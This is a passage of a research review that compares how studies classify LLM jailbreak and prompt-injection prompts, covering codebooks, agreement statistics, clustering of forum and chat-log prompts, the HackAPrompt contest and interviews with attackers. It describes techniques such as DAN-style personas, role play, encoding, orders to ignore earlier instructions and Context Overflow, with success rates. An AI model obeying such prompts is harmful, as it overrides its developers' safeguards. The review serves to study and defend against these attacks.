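Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, also drew on Jailbreak Chat and added prompts from FlowGPT (a prompt-sharing site), GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They left out prompts that forum users had voted down and removed duplicates, but kept the many variants of well-known prompts such as DAN. This left 448 prompts.

Three researchers read the prompts independently and proposed categories and patterns, which the team revised until it agreed on a codebook. Two coders then applied the codebook and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. The scheme has ten patterns in four categories, plus a fifth category for combinations.

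| Category | What the prompt does | Prompts | Share of 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Asks the model to imitate another AI or an altered version of itself | 218 | 48.7% |
| Role play | Sets up a character or a fictional world | 141 | 31.5% |
| Structured response | Dictates the form of the answer | 42 | 9.4% |
| Hybrid strategies | Combines several strategies | 37 | 8.3% |
| Disguised intent | Gives a harmless reason for the request | 10 | 2.2% |

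Yu and colleagues do not specify whether the kappa is for the categories or the patterns. If it is for the categories, and both coders used them at about the rates in the table, chance agreement was about 0.35. A kappa of 0.873 then means that they agreed on about 92% of the prompts and disagreed on about 37, which is good even by Krippendorff's stricter convention. The coders could still have disagreed on most of the ten disguised-intent prompts, because disagreement on so few prompts would barely change the overall kappa.

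The figure is also weaker evidence than it would be for new prompts, because the researchers had already fitted the codebook to these 448 and the variants of DAN are not independent cases. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the two coders came from the team that wrote the definitions. Outsiders can recheck only part of the work, since the file of prompts they released has a column for the category but none for the pattern.

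The hybrid category lets coders give every prompt a single label, but it hides which strategies the prompt combines. It also seems to catch fewer combinations than multi-label coding does. The percentages that Liu and colleagues published are consistent with 59 prompts that used only pretending, 17 that combined it with another group and two that did not use it. Combinations therefore made up 22% of their collection, while hybrids made up 8% of the later one. Both the prompts and the coding rules differ between the two collections. A coder who can freely add a second label will probably record minor elements that would not be enough to make a prompt a hybrid.

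Most of the study's human annotation concerns the models' responses. Six annotators graded responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 on a four-level scale from refusal to detailed answer. Two annotators graded each response independently, and a third settled disagreements. The kappa of 0.873 does not measure agreement on these grades.

Yu and colleagues used the grades to compare the effects of technique and question topic, counting any response other than a refusal as a success. Average success rates for the five categories of technique ranged only from 0.20 for structured response to 0.29 for hybrids. The topic of the question mattered more. Every category had a higher success rate on misinformation (0.31 to 0.40) than any category had on explicit content (0.04 to 0.16). A developer who knew only a prompt's technique would therefore have had a poor idea of how likely it was to work.

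### Matching the two lists of patterns

Both teams ended up with ten patterns, but the lists overlap only in part. The comparison below goes by the written definitions.

| Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Text continuation | Text continuation | Match |
| Program execution | Program execution | Match |
| Translation | Language translation | Match |
| Research experiment | Research and testing | Close match |
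| Character role play | Defined persona; imagined scenario | Split in two |
| Superior model; sudo mode | Superior mode | Merged |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Nearest is superior mode | Partial |
| Assumed responsibility | None | Dropped |
| Logical reasoning | None | Dropped |
| None | Joking pretext; opposite mode; alternate model | New |

The two schemes match most closely on prompts that give the model a different task. Text continuation, program execution and translation make up most of the attention shifting category in the first scheme and all of the structured response category in the second. The two categories also have similar shares, at 6% and 9%.

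The schemes differ most on personas. Yu and colleagues separate fictional characters from fictional AIs, and they count DAN, opposite mode and alternate model as AIs. The earlier scheme would class nearly all of these AI prompts as pretending, and probably as character role play. Role play in some form therefore covers at least 90% of the earlier collection and 31% of the later one, although both teams used prompts from the same website. Adding virtual AI simulation raises the second figure to 80%, and some of the hybrids would raise it further. Much of the apparent difference between the collections comes from how the researchers classified fictional AIs.

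Neither list has a pattern for encodings or deliberate misspellings. Yu and colleagues excluded them on purpose by limiting the study to prompts that read naturally. In the invented example of the retired swindler, a coder using either list could record the persona but would have to force the encoding into the translation pattern or ignore it.

Yu and colleagues also asked 92 participants to write prompts that would make ChatGPT produce a fake news story. Novices came up with a pattern that was not among the original ten, which the researchers called "Protective Imperative", in which the user claims that an answer would keep someone safe. It fitted easily into the disguised-intent category, so the broad categories covered the new prompts better than the list of patterns did. Disguised intent was also one of the novices' common strategies, although it accounted for only ten of the 448 forum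 prompts. Forum counts may reflect what people like to share more than what they think of on their own.

### Technique and intent as separate axes

A jailbreak template with an empty slot for a question has no specific hazard until someone fills the slot. Both teams wrote the harmful questions themselves, 40 in the first study and 161 in the second, and sorted them separately from the prompts. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) made this distinction part of their taxonomy by classifying each attack by technique and by the attacker's intent, which they treated as independent dimensions.

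Their technique axis adapts the levels at which linguists describe language:

| Level | What the attack exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic | Script, spelling or encoding | A request in encoded text |
| Lexical | Particular words or strings | A computer-generated string added to a request |
| Morpho-syntactic | Sentence structure | An unfinished sentence for the model to complete |
| Semantic | Literal meaning | A direct order to drop earlier instructions |
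| Pragmatic | Context and implied meaning | Role-play or pleading |

The intent axis has three categories. Information leakage covers attempts to obtain hidden or private text, such as an application's system prompt. Misaligned content generation covers harmful or offensive output. Performance degradation means making a system fail at its job, for example by getting a translation tool to print a slogan. Many researchers would call the last of these prompt injection, but Rao and colleagues use "jailbreak" for any malicious text meant to make a model depart from its developer's intent.

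Rao and colleagues allow an attack to have several labels on each axis, and one of their examples combines three techniques and has two intents. They also label an attack's intent separately from its effect. If an attempt to extract a system prompt only stops the model from responding, the intent is information leakage and the effect is performance degradation. This lets a developer record harmful effects that the attacker did not intend.

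The checks did not test the axes. Rao and colleagues wrote 55 attacks to cover the categories, modeling them on ones they had found on social media, in videos and in earlier research. They then combined 37 of the attacks with 100 ordinary inputs each to make 3,700 test prompts. No independent coder had to classify an unfamiliar prompt.

Two annotators judged each of 800 model outputs on whether the model had abandoned its assigned task and whether the attacker had got what they wanted. A third annotator settled disagreements. Their kappa of 0.6 measures agreement on these judgments, not how reliably people can apply the taxonomy.

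It was also hard to judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Rao and colleagues compared simple automatic tests with GPT-4's verdicts on about 33,700 outputs. The two methods agreed on 61% of them, and the published counts give a kappa of only 0.20. The attacks sometimes worked on GPT-4 itself while it was assessing them.

Rao and colleagues believe their five levels are exhaustive for attackers who cannot access the model's parameters, because they derived the levels from first principles. They do not claim this for the subtypes, which came from known attacks. When they mapped an early forum collection onto their scheme, they placed its DAN variants under pragmatic techniques and most of its harms under misaligned content. Coders would probably agree on such broad labels, but the labels would hardly distinguish one forum prompt from another.

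The levels can also be hard to separate. When Rao and colleagues sorted the techniques from another study, they listed poems and style instructions as both orthographic and pragmatic. A multi-label scheme allows this, but coders need to know when the second label applies. Their main boundary rule is that an attack is semantic if meaning plays "the most pivotal role". Coders must therefore judge which part of the attack matters most, which is difficult when several parts work together.

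### Coding sentences instead of prompts

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, reused the 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and their ten patterns, and added a finer level of coding by sorting each prompt's sentences into eight types of component. Two authors and an outside security researcher coded the prompts separately, then merged their labels through discussion. They gave no agreement figure for the separate labels.

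They then had GPT-4 classify 841 sentences from 50 of the prompts. It matched the merged labels on 80.26%.

| Component | What the sentence does | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scene introduction | Gives the background | 61% |
| Subject characteristic | Describes a character's traits | 88% |
| Task operation | States actions to perform or rules to follow | 71% |
| Output specification | Asks for certain content or a format | 75% |
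| Output constraint | Rules out certain content | 88% |
| Dialogue example | Shows a sample response | 88% |
| Requirement reminder | Repeats an earlier rule | 66% |
| Question placeholder | Holds the slot for the question | 92% |

GPT-4's most common error was to label scene introductions as subject characteristics, which it did for 23% of them. Feng and colleagues explain that a sentence about a world without moral rules also implies something about the characters in it. The three human coders may well have had the same trouble. If they often disagreed about such sentences before their discussion, the definitions are partly at fault, but the merged labels don't show whether they did.

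Nine in ten of these prompts share one pattern, character role play, and coding by sentence shows how they differ within it. It also lets researchers remove or replace one component and see whether the prompt still works, which is closer to testing a cause than comparing success rates between categories. In a case study, an expert altered the components of a successful role-play prompt one by one. Success against GPT-3.5 dropped much further when he deleted or replaced the character's traits than when he changed anything else, and he saw similar results with some other prompts. He had helped to code the corpus and chose the prompts himself, so the case study is more a demonstration than a controlled experiment.

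Yu and colleagues found something similar when they edited one especially effective prompt. Removing its statements about the character's lack of ethics, or its instructions never to refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. Renaming the characters made little difference. If this holds more widely, the label "role play" combines elements that affect a prompt's success with others that have little effect, and only the finer coding separates them.

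Counting sentences introduces its own distortion by giving long prompts more weight. In the collection of 448, virtual AI simulation prompts averaged 359 words and disguised-intent prompts only 40, so a typical prompt of the first kind would have about nine times the weight. The 841 sentences are also not independent tests of GPT-4, because they come from only 50 prompts and neighboring sentences share a context. Some techniques also span several sentences. A story that moves step by step towards a harmful request may contain no single sentence that looks like an attack.

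### What later researchers kept and changed

Two later papers kept the ten patterns from 2023, although these came from only 78 prompts. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the 2024 version of the original paper, uses the same prompts, patterns and three groups, and adds three months of tracking how well the prompts worked. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* also keeps the three groups and adds five patterns from newer prompts. Four of these fit into the existing groups, but the fifth, a moral argument for breaking the rules, needed a new group.

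The reuse also shows that the original definitions left room for interpretation. In the 2025 version, "superior model" and "simulate jailbreaking" have identical descriptions, so nobody could tell them apart from the codebook alone. Assumed responsibility was almost as common as character role play in 2023, with 62 prompts against 70, but the 2025 counts are 12 and 112. The collections may differ, but the most likely explanation is that the new coders understood the pattern differently.

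The 2025 study used its hand-coded labels to train a separate classifier for each pattern, with accuracy above 80%, and then used these classifiers to label the remaining prompts. For rare patterns, this accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier can detect the pattern, since one that never assigned it would score even higher.

Researchers building later taxonomies have not agreed on how many labels a prompt should have. Maple and colleagues assign each attack one category based on its dominant mechanism, so their scheme does not record combinations as the 2023 schemes could. Other researchers replaced hand-made categories with automatic clustering, which groups prompts by text similarity.

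No study seems to have coded community prompts on several independent dimensions and reported accuracy against expert labels for each one. Two recent papers come closest. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) compares language-model labels with those of two human annotators, but for a single set of categories. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) scores user messages on four linguistic dimensions, but the messages come from a clinical-training chatbot, and the aim is to predict whether each is a jailbreak. The gap is partly due to the forum data, because coders cannot label the hazard in a template whose slot is empty. A study of this kind would need complete prompts, such as those in chat logs.

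### What agreement among authors establishes

Discussing categories until the team reaches consensus is a reasonable way to build a taxonomy because it forces the team to put vague ideas into words. It also shows that the categories can cover the prompts the team read, though this is a modest achievement because the team could keep changing the categories until they fit those prompts.

Consensus labels don't show how hard the decisions were. The three authors who coded the 78 prompts might have disagreed about five of them after the first round, or about forty, and the published scheme would look the same. They had already labeled the prompts independently, so they could have calculated a kappa for the first round without any more labeling. A kappa from the second round, calculated before they compared results, would have been even more useful because they had revised the categories by then.

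Consensus is also weak evidence of whether outsiders would apply the labels the same way. What happened to the "assumed responsibility" label suggests that a one-line definition was not enough to convey its intended meaning.

Consensus within one team also does not show that its categories are the right ones. Coders settled their differences in both ten-pattern schemes, but one scheme treats a fictional AI as a kind of pretending while the other gives it a category of its own. Neither is wrong, and to choose between them, a developer would need to know whether a defense trained on fictional humans also stops fictional AIs, which coders cannot determine through discussion.

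The kappa of 0.873 is the best evidence of reliability for any of these schemes because the coders applied a finished codebook, although they applied it to the same prompts used to build it.

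## Grouping forum and chat-log prompts by computer

Hand-made categories can only reflect what the researchers noticed while reading. In clustering, an algorithm measures how similar the prompts are and groups similar ones together, and people name the groups afterwards. Clustering needs no codebook and can handle more prompts than a team could read, but someone still has to decide what "similar" means. Of two studies from 2023 and 2024, one compared the wording of prompts and the other compared descriptions of the tactics in them.

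### Which prompts counted as jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the JailbreakHub collection. In the study's final version, it covers prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023.

| Platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 chat servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
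| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Shen and colleagues relied mostly on the people who posted the prompts to identify jailbreaks. They generally treated a prompt as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one, or if it came from a forum or website devoted to jailbreaks. They also manually reviewed the prompts they extracted from Reddit and Discord.

To test the result, three people separately labeled 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 regular prompts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925. If they used the two labels about equally often, one of them disagreed with the other two on about 22 of the 400 prompts. This shows that people can tell a jailbreak from a regular prompt, but it does not test the groups the algorithm later produced. Shen and colleagues do not say how often the three overruled the original tags. If even 1% of all the regular prompts were really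 jailbreaks, the collection would have missed about 137 jailbreaks.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, reused the collection, called its labels inaccurate and relabeled the jailbreaks by hand. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because they wanted only jailbreaks that work with any harmful question. Still, they did not consider the labels good enough to train a detector, despite the high kappa.

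### From similar wording to named groups

Shen and colleagues first compared every jailbreak with every other by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common similarity score based on this distance is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to the length of the longer text. Turning "sailor" into "tailor" takes one edit in six characters, so the similarity is 0.83.

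They then drew a graph in which each prompt is a point and a link joins two prompts if their similarity exceeds 0.5. They chose this threshold after looking at the distribution of scores. It kept about 4,500 of the 986,310 possible links, or 0.457%.

The Louvain algorithm divided the graph into groups, which Shen and colleagues call communities. It starts with every prompt in a group of its own and moves prompts into neighboring groups whenever this increases a score called modularity. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. Modularity compares the links inside groups with the number expected if the links were random:

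Q = Σ [L_c / L − (D_c / 2L)²]

L is the number of links in the graph, L_c is the number of those links inside group c, and D_c is the number of link ends attached to the group's members. Shen and colleagues weighted links by similarity, so their version adds up their weights instead of counting links.

Louvain found 131 groups with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 groups, with modularity from 0.803 to 0.845. However, a graph made of separate pieces gets a high modularity almost automatically; ten unconnected pieces of equal size give 0.90. The threshold had removed more than 99% of the possible links, so the graph was probably in many pieces before the algorithms ran. The scores show that forum jailbreaks come in groups of near-copies, but not that each group is a distinct kind of attack.

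About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and Shen and colleagues named only the 11 larger groups. For each one, they listed its ten most distinctive terms, picked the prompt closest to all the others, and marked the phrases it shared with them. They then read the prompts and chose a name.

| Group | What its prompts have in common |
|---|---|
| Basic | The original DAN persona and close variants |
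| Advanced | A supposed developer mode, combined with other techniques |
| Start Prompt | A special opening that sets the model's behavior |
| Guidelines | New guidelines in place of the developer's |
| Toxic | A demand for profanity in every sentence |
| Opposite | Two roles, one of which always contradicts the other |
| Virtualization | An attack set inside a simulated world |
| Exception | A claim that the usual ethical rules do not apply this time |
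| Anarchy | A push for unethical or amoral answers |
| Narrative | A demand for answers in the form of a story |
| Fictional | Invented places and characters |

The names are based on different criteria. "Opposite" describes a technique, "Toxic" describes the output, and "Basic" and "Advanced" only describe how elaborate the prompts are. Advanced prompts contain orders to ignore earlier instructions, claims of special privileges, misleading statements about the model's knowledge and a ban on leaving questions unanswered. Coders using one of the multi-label schemes from 2023 would have given such a prompt several labels. Shen and colleagues still identified these techniques manually, by reading the phrases the prompts shared.

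### How the groups changed during 2023

The first Basic prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. The last Basic prompt dates from October, and Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes may have ended the group's spread. Advanced prompts appeared from February to November and averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for Basic prompts. Exception and Narrative, the newest of the 11 groups, appeared only on the website FlowGPT, starting after May.

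Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The Anarchy group took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to share the prompts publicly. Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks until August, but websites supplied more than 75% from September.

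Larger groups lasted longer and spread more widely, averaging seven sources, 24 user accounts and 208 days, compared with two sources, two accounts and 42 days for small groups. Shen and colleagues suspect that people copy and adapt prompts that work. This is plausible, but a group that lasts longer also has more time to grow, so the figures do not show whether size or long life came first. Some dates also depend on when a source stopped updating, as Jailbreak Chat did after May.

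*PrompTrend* (2025) later traced 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to Discord. This is consistent with the shift to websites, because a prompt can appear first on Discord and then spread mainly through a website.

Piet and colleagues measured how such changes affect a jailbreak detector. When trained on the first month of their data, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts. They concluded that reusable jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up, which is consistent with users editing shared templates. But they filled part of the dataset by sampling Jailbreak Chat prompts each day in proportion to their votes. The sampling therefore makes popular templates recur, which probably makes the change look more gradual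 than it was.

### Tactics extracted from chat logs

*Do Anything Now* covers prompts that people chose to share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large logs of real chatbot conversations. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, sent each prompt to a model with light safety training, and kept the prompt only if another model classified the response as harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts.

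The second filter was meant to remove plain harmful requests, but a plain request could pass if the lightly trained model answered it. The filter would probably have removed attacks in an encoding that this model could not read.

The researchers read about 200 of the remaining prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then reduced every prompt to the plain request behind it, compared the two versions and listed every tactic that turned the request into the prompt. It could choose from the 35 or define new ones, and it had to quote the relevant passage and explain its choice. It listed 105,438 tactics in total, about six per prompt.

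Many of these were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers clustered the definitions. An embedding model converted each definition into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Clustering with a threshold of 0.75 produced 5,688 clusters. The researchers ran the same extraction on other collections, including 666 jailbreaks from an earlier version of Shen and colleagues' data.

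| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Forum jailbreaks | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| HH-RLHF (safety-training data) | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |

The paper concludes that chat logs contain the richest set of tactics. This may be true, but the comparison does not establish it, because a larger collection will nearly always produce more clusters. The forum jailbreaks had slightly more tactics per prompt than the logs, and that measure depends less on the size of the collection.

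The two logs also overlap surprisingly little. Only about 740 clusters appeared in both, assuming the clusters stayed the same when the researchers combined the logs. Users of the two services may have used different tactics, or the 0.75 threshold may have been too strict and left many rewordings of one definition in separate clusters.

GPT-4's instructions could have inflated the counts because they described every prompt as a jailbreak version of a simpler request and called for an exhaustive list of tactics, although they also warned against inventing irrelevant ones. Some of the 35 original tactics are barely techniques, such as asking politely or requesting a very long story. Another tactic, playing a sexual character, combines a technique with a hazard.

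The published examples of clusters vary in coherence. One contains seven ways of saying that a prompt sets its request in a fictional scenario, which a human coder would probably also group together. But a cluster about playing a rule-breaking character also includes threats to the model's existence, which is a different technique.

The paper's description of the extraction mentions no human check of the tactics GPT-4 extracted or of the clusters. People read prompts only to write the initial list, so precision and recall are not available for the 105,438 tactics.

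Two experiments give indirect evidence that the tactics are useful. In the first, the researchers had a model combine a few tactics into new attacks on GPT-4. The success rate was 79.9%, about the same as the 78.6% of PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites an attack. Combining tactics was better than PAIR at finding several different successful attacks within 30 tries, with an average score of 60.1% against 44.9%. In the second, a model trained on examples built from the tactics resisted forum jailbreaks much better than a model with the usual training data. The tactics therefore capture something real about how jailbreaks work, but neither experiment tests whether the boundaries between the clusters are in the right place.

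*The Art of the Jailbreak* also combines users' tactics with plain requests, but it uses six models to sort the requests into a fixed list of categories.

### Shared wording and shared tactics

Edit distance mostly detects copying. If someone changes only the character's name in a template, the two versions stay in the same group. If someone has the same idea independently or translates the template, their prompt will usually end up in a different group. Shen and colleagues' method is therefore good for tracing how a template spreads but poor for counting how many people use a technique.

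Length also affects the groups. With the scaling described above, two texts cannot reach a similarity of 0.5 if one is more than twice as long as the other, even if the longer one contains all of the shorter one. The average Basic prompt is less than half as long as the average Advanced one. If Shen and colleagues scaled the scores this way, length alone would keep most pairs of Basic and Advanced prompts below 0.5.

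A small edit can also change a prompt's effect on a model much more than it changes the similarity score. OpenAI's November 2023 version of ChatGPT resisted most known jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the prompts' success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. The edited prompts would very likely have stayed in their groups, so group membership is a poor guide to whether a particular version of a prompt still works.

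Grouping by tactic avoids some of these problems. Two prompts with no sentence in common can share a tactic, and one prompt can have several tactics, whereas Louvain puts each prompt in a single group. In the invented example of the retired swindler, GPT-4 could have listed both the persona and the encoding. Edit distance would have grouped the prompt with others copied from the same template, or left it on its own. But tactics, unlike wording, can't be measured directly from the text. GPT-4 has to interpret the prompt, and any mistake it makes carries over into the clusters.

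Comparing the meaning of whole prompts would not solve this. Shen and colleagues tried it on their full collection and found that most jailbreaks were similar in meaning to regular prompts for games and role-play. Clustering by meaning could therefore group a jailbreak with a prompt for a harmless adventure game.

### How to check a cluster

Researchers can test whether clusters are stable by changing the threshold, the algorithm or the random starting point and checking whether the same prompts stay together. Shen and colleagues compared four algorithms, but only by modularity and number of groups, and two algorithms could each produce 130 groups containing different prompts. Shen and colleagues do not report how the groups change at thresholds of 0.4 or 0.6, and *WildTeaming at Scale* reports only one threshold.

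People can also judge pairs of prompts, some from the same cluster and some from different ones, without knowing which are which. If they cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, the clusters do not match any distinction that people recognize. Neither study reports such a test. Naming the clusters cannot replace it, because someone who knows that a set of prompts was grouped together will usually find something the prompts have in common.

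Comparing the clusters with a coded scheme is the most direct way to test whether they group prompts by technique. Neither study reports doing this, although Shen and colleagues' collection includes 79 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, and Liu and colleagues had already sorted prompts from that website into ten patterns.

Damianakis and Psounis ran this test in 2026 on 4,663 prompt-injection templates. They removed the payloads, used an algorithm to sort the templates into 33 clusters, and compared the clusters with their technique labels. Their main measure, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groupings.

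| How they grouped the templates | Match with technique labels |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, with an instruction to represent how the attack is built | 0.51 |
| Same embedding model, no instruction | 0.36 |
| A different embedding model | 0.26 |
| By source benchmark, with no clustering | 0.40 |

A score of 1 was impossible because the labels formed 631 different combinations and there were only 33 clusters. But without the instruction, clustering matched the labels less well than sorting the templates by source. Switching the algorithm to HDBSCAN, which chooses the number of clusters itself, lowered the score to 0.09, because it found only two clusters in the best set of embeddings.

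Damianakis and Psounis also found that two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98% of the time when they used the same techniques and 39% of the time when they used different ones. When the templates came from different benchmarks, only 0.3% of pairs with the same techniques shared a cluster, compared with 15% of random pairs. Each benchmark's writing style affected the clustering more than the technique did. Researchers who cluster jailbreaks from several forums could likewise mistake each community's habits for different kinds of attack.

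## Categories taken from attackers: a competition and an interview study

Forum posts and chat logs rarely show what a prompt's writer was trying to do. Two research projects from the first year of ChatGPT instead studied people who knew they were attacking a model. One recorded contestants' attempts in a competition, and the other interviewed 28 practitioners.

### A competition with a fixed target

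*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that ran in May and June 2023 and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. Each of its ten challenges imitated an application built on a language model, such as a translation bot. Contestants could write the user's input but not change the developer's instructions. They had to make the model output exactly the phrase "I have been PWNED" (gaming slang for being beaten) or, in one challenge, a secret key from the instructions. Success was therefore easy to check automatically, and nobody had to produce harmful content.

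Contestants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FlanT5-XXL, a smaller open model. Some challenges blocked certain words or letters. The last accepted only emojis, and nobody solved it. Many researchers would call these attacks prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, because the target phrase was harmless and the main obstacle was the developer's instructions. Schulhoff and colleagues call both "prompt hacking".

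The roughly 600,000 prompts come from two sources:

| Source | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Playground, where anyone could try out prompts | 560,161 | 8% |
| Entries submitted for the leaderboard | 41,596 | 83% |

The dataset's documentation gives higher totals, 589,331 and 58,257, perhaps because most of the published analysis leaves out the emoji challenge. Leaderboard entries were files containing a team's solutions to several challenges. A team that improved one solution would normally resubmit the others, so the 83% probably counts many successes more than once.

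### How the hierarchy was built and checked

Schulhoff and colleagues started from earlier research. They listed the techniques they found, removed near-duplicates, chose one definition for each, and added attacks from the contest that nobody had described before. Their hierarchy has 29 techniques, and these are some of its main groups:

| Group | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Simple instruction | Gives the model one adversarial order |
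| Compound instruction | Combines two or more orders |
| Context switching | Extends the developer's task, or seems to end it so that another can begin |
| Obfuscation | Hides words by encoding, misspelling or translating them |
| Task deflection | Disguises the request as a different task |
| Cognitive hacking | Gives the model a role that makes it easier to control |

The techniques are linked in two ways. One technique can be a kind of another, as misspelling is a kind of obfuscation, or it can contain another as a part. For example, an order to ignore earlier instructions usually comes with a simple instruction about what to do instead. Unlike Yu and colleagues' single "hybrid" category, this second kind of link shows which techniques a combined attack contains.

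Some of the techniques did not come from contestants. Virtualization moves the model towards a suitable context over several messages, but each contest entry was a single input. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a second technique as theoretical, and an associate of theirs discovered a third just before the contest began.

To estimate how common each technique was, they had GPT-4 classify 1,000 prompts, about one in 600, using their descriptions of the techniques. They report that GPT-4 agreed with their own labels about 75% of the time. They do not say how many prompts they labeled themselves, how many people did the labeling or how they counted partial matches, and they give no kappa. If they labeled 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be about 67% to 83%.

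The 75% agreement may also overstate how well GPT-4 labels prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues say that simple or compound instructions occur in almost every prompt, so a coder could get those labels right without reading closely. If those labels count towards the 75%, agreement on the more informative ones was probably lower.

Even the main finding is unclear. According to the text, the most common technique after simple and compound instructions was telling the model to ignore its context, but according to the chart's caption, it was continuing the context with an extra instruction. The two findings would lead a defender to different priorities, because a filter can look for orders to ignore earlier instructions, while an addition that reads like part of the task is harder to spot.

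### A technique that contestants invented

ChatGPT often produced the target phrase and then kept writing, which did not count as a success. The model could handle only a limited number of tokens across prompt and response, so one team added thousands of tokens to the input to leave room for only a very short response. Schulhoff and colleagues named this technique Context Overflow and believe it explains the sudden jumps in prompt length during the contest.

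It spread despite a scoring rule that penalized long prompts:

score = m × d × (10,000 − prompt length in tokens)

Here d is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and m is 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other models. (The published formula has 100,000 in place of 10,000, but the worked example and the leaderboard scores use 10,000.) For the ninth challenge, the rule gives these scores to three solutions that the leading teams reported:

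| Solution | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt for FlanT5-XXL | 36 | 89,676 |
| Context Overflow on ChatGPT | 4,041 | 107,262 |
| Winning team's final prompt for ChatGPT | 227 | 175,914 |

The bonus for ChatGPT outweighed the penalty for 4,000 extra tokens. The winning team also used Context Overflow at first, then found a way to do without it. The second-place team linked the technique to an oversight by the organizers, who had set a maximum response length for the other models but not for ChatGPT.

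Schulhoff and colleagues added Context Overflow to their scheme with a one-sentence definition. It is a real technique, but it was unusually valuable in the contest because the rules required the model to output an exact phrase. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot does not care if the model adds a closing remark. Exact output matters more when another program will read it as a command, and Schulhoff and colleagues say their rule imitates that situation.

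### How the target and the prizes shaped the attacks

GPT-3 received only 10% of the playground prompts, compared with 49% for ChatGPT and 41% for FlanT5-XXL. The organizers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default and had weaker defenses than ChatGPT. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to two incentives, a score bonus for using ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize, out of $37,500 in total, for the best FlanT5-XXL entry.

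The rules probably also affected which techniques contestants used. The output had to match exactly, so contestants often told the model to leave out the final period. Schulhoff and colleagues use such a prompt as their example of a compound instruction, a category that would be smaller in a contest that ignored punctuation. Blocked words and letters encouraged obfuscation, so the share of obfuscated prompts depends partly on how many challenges had filters.

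The length penalty favored short prompts. Early in the contest, the second-place team's ChatGPT solutions to the first eight challenges had between 8 and 42 tokens, whereas the basic DAN prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from forums averaged 426. Elaborate personas are therefore likely to be rarer in the contest data than on forums, however well they work. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had a different bias because it rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks, which favors templates that contestants can reuse quickly.

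A few teams can also account for a large share of the prompts. The second-place team reports sending 22,000 prompts to FlanT5-XXL, equal to nearly a tenth of all the playground prompts for that model. Some of them came from a program that tried combinations of words.

Because every contestant tried to elicit the same harmless phrase, the data also contain no attempts to obtain harmful output. The contest provides good evidence that certain techniques can override a developer's instructions, but poor evidence of how common those techniques are elsewhere.

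### Interviews with people who attack models

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each to suggest others. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and asked them to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. Participants included security professionals, researchers, students, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, though some did it for work.

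The study uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from interviews or observations instead of testing one they already have. Inie and colleagues coded 1,603 minutes of recordings in four rounds:

| Round | Interviews | Who coded them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Two authors together |
| B | 10 | Three authors, who divided the interviews between them |
| C | 2 | All three together |
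| D | 13 | The first author alone |

One of the three coders had been an interviewee and joined after the first round. The coding produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages. To build the taxonomy, Inie and colleagues reread the 190 passages tagged "strategy" and the 134 tagged "tool", listed the approaches they found, and sorted them into specific techniques and broader strategies. They then went back to the passages and adjusted their descriptions. Most technique names are the participants' own words, while the researchers named the strategies and the five categories above them.

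| Category | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language: changes the form of the prompt | Code and encode; prompt injection; stylizing | 15 |
| Rhetoric: persuades the model as one might persuade a person | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 5 |
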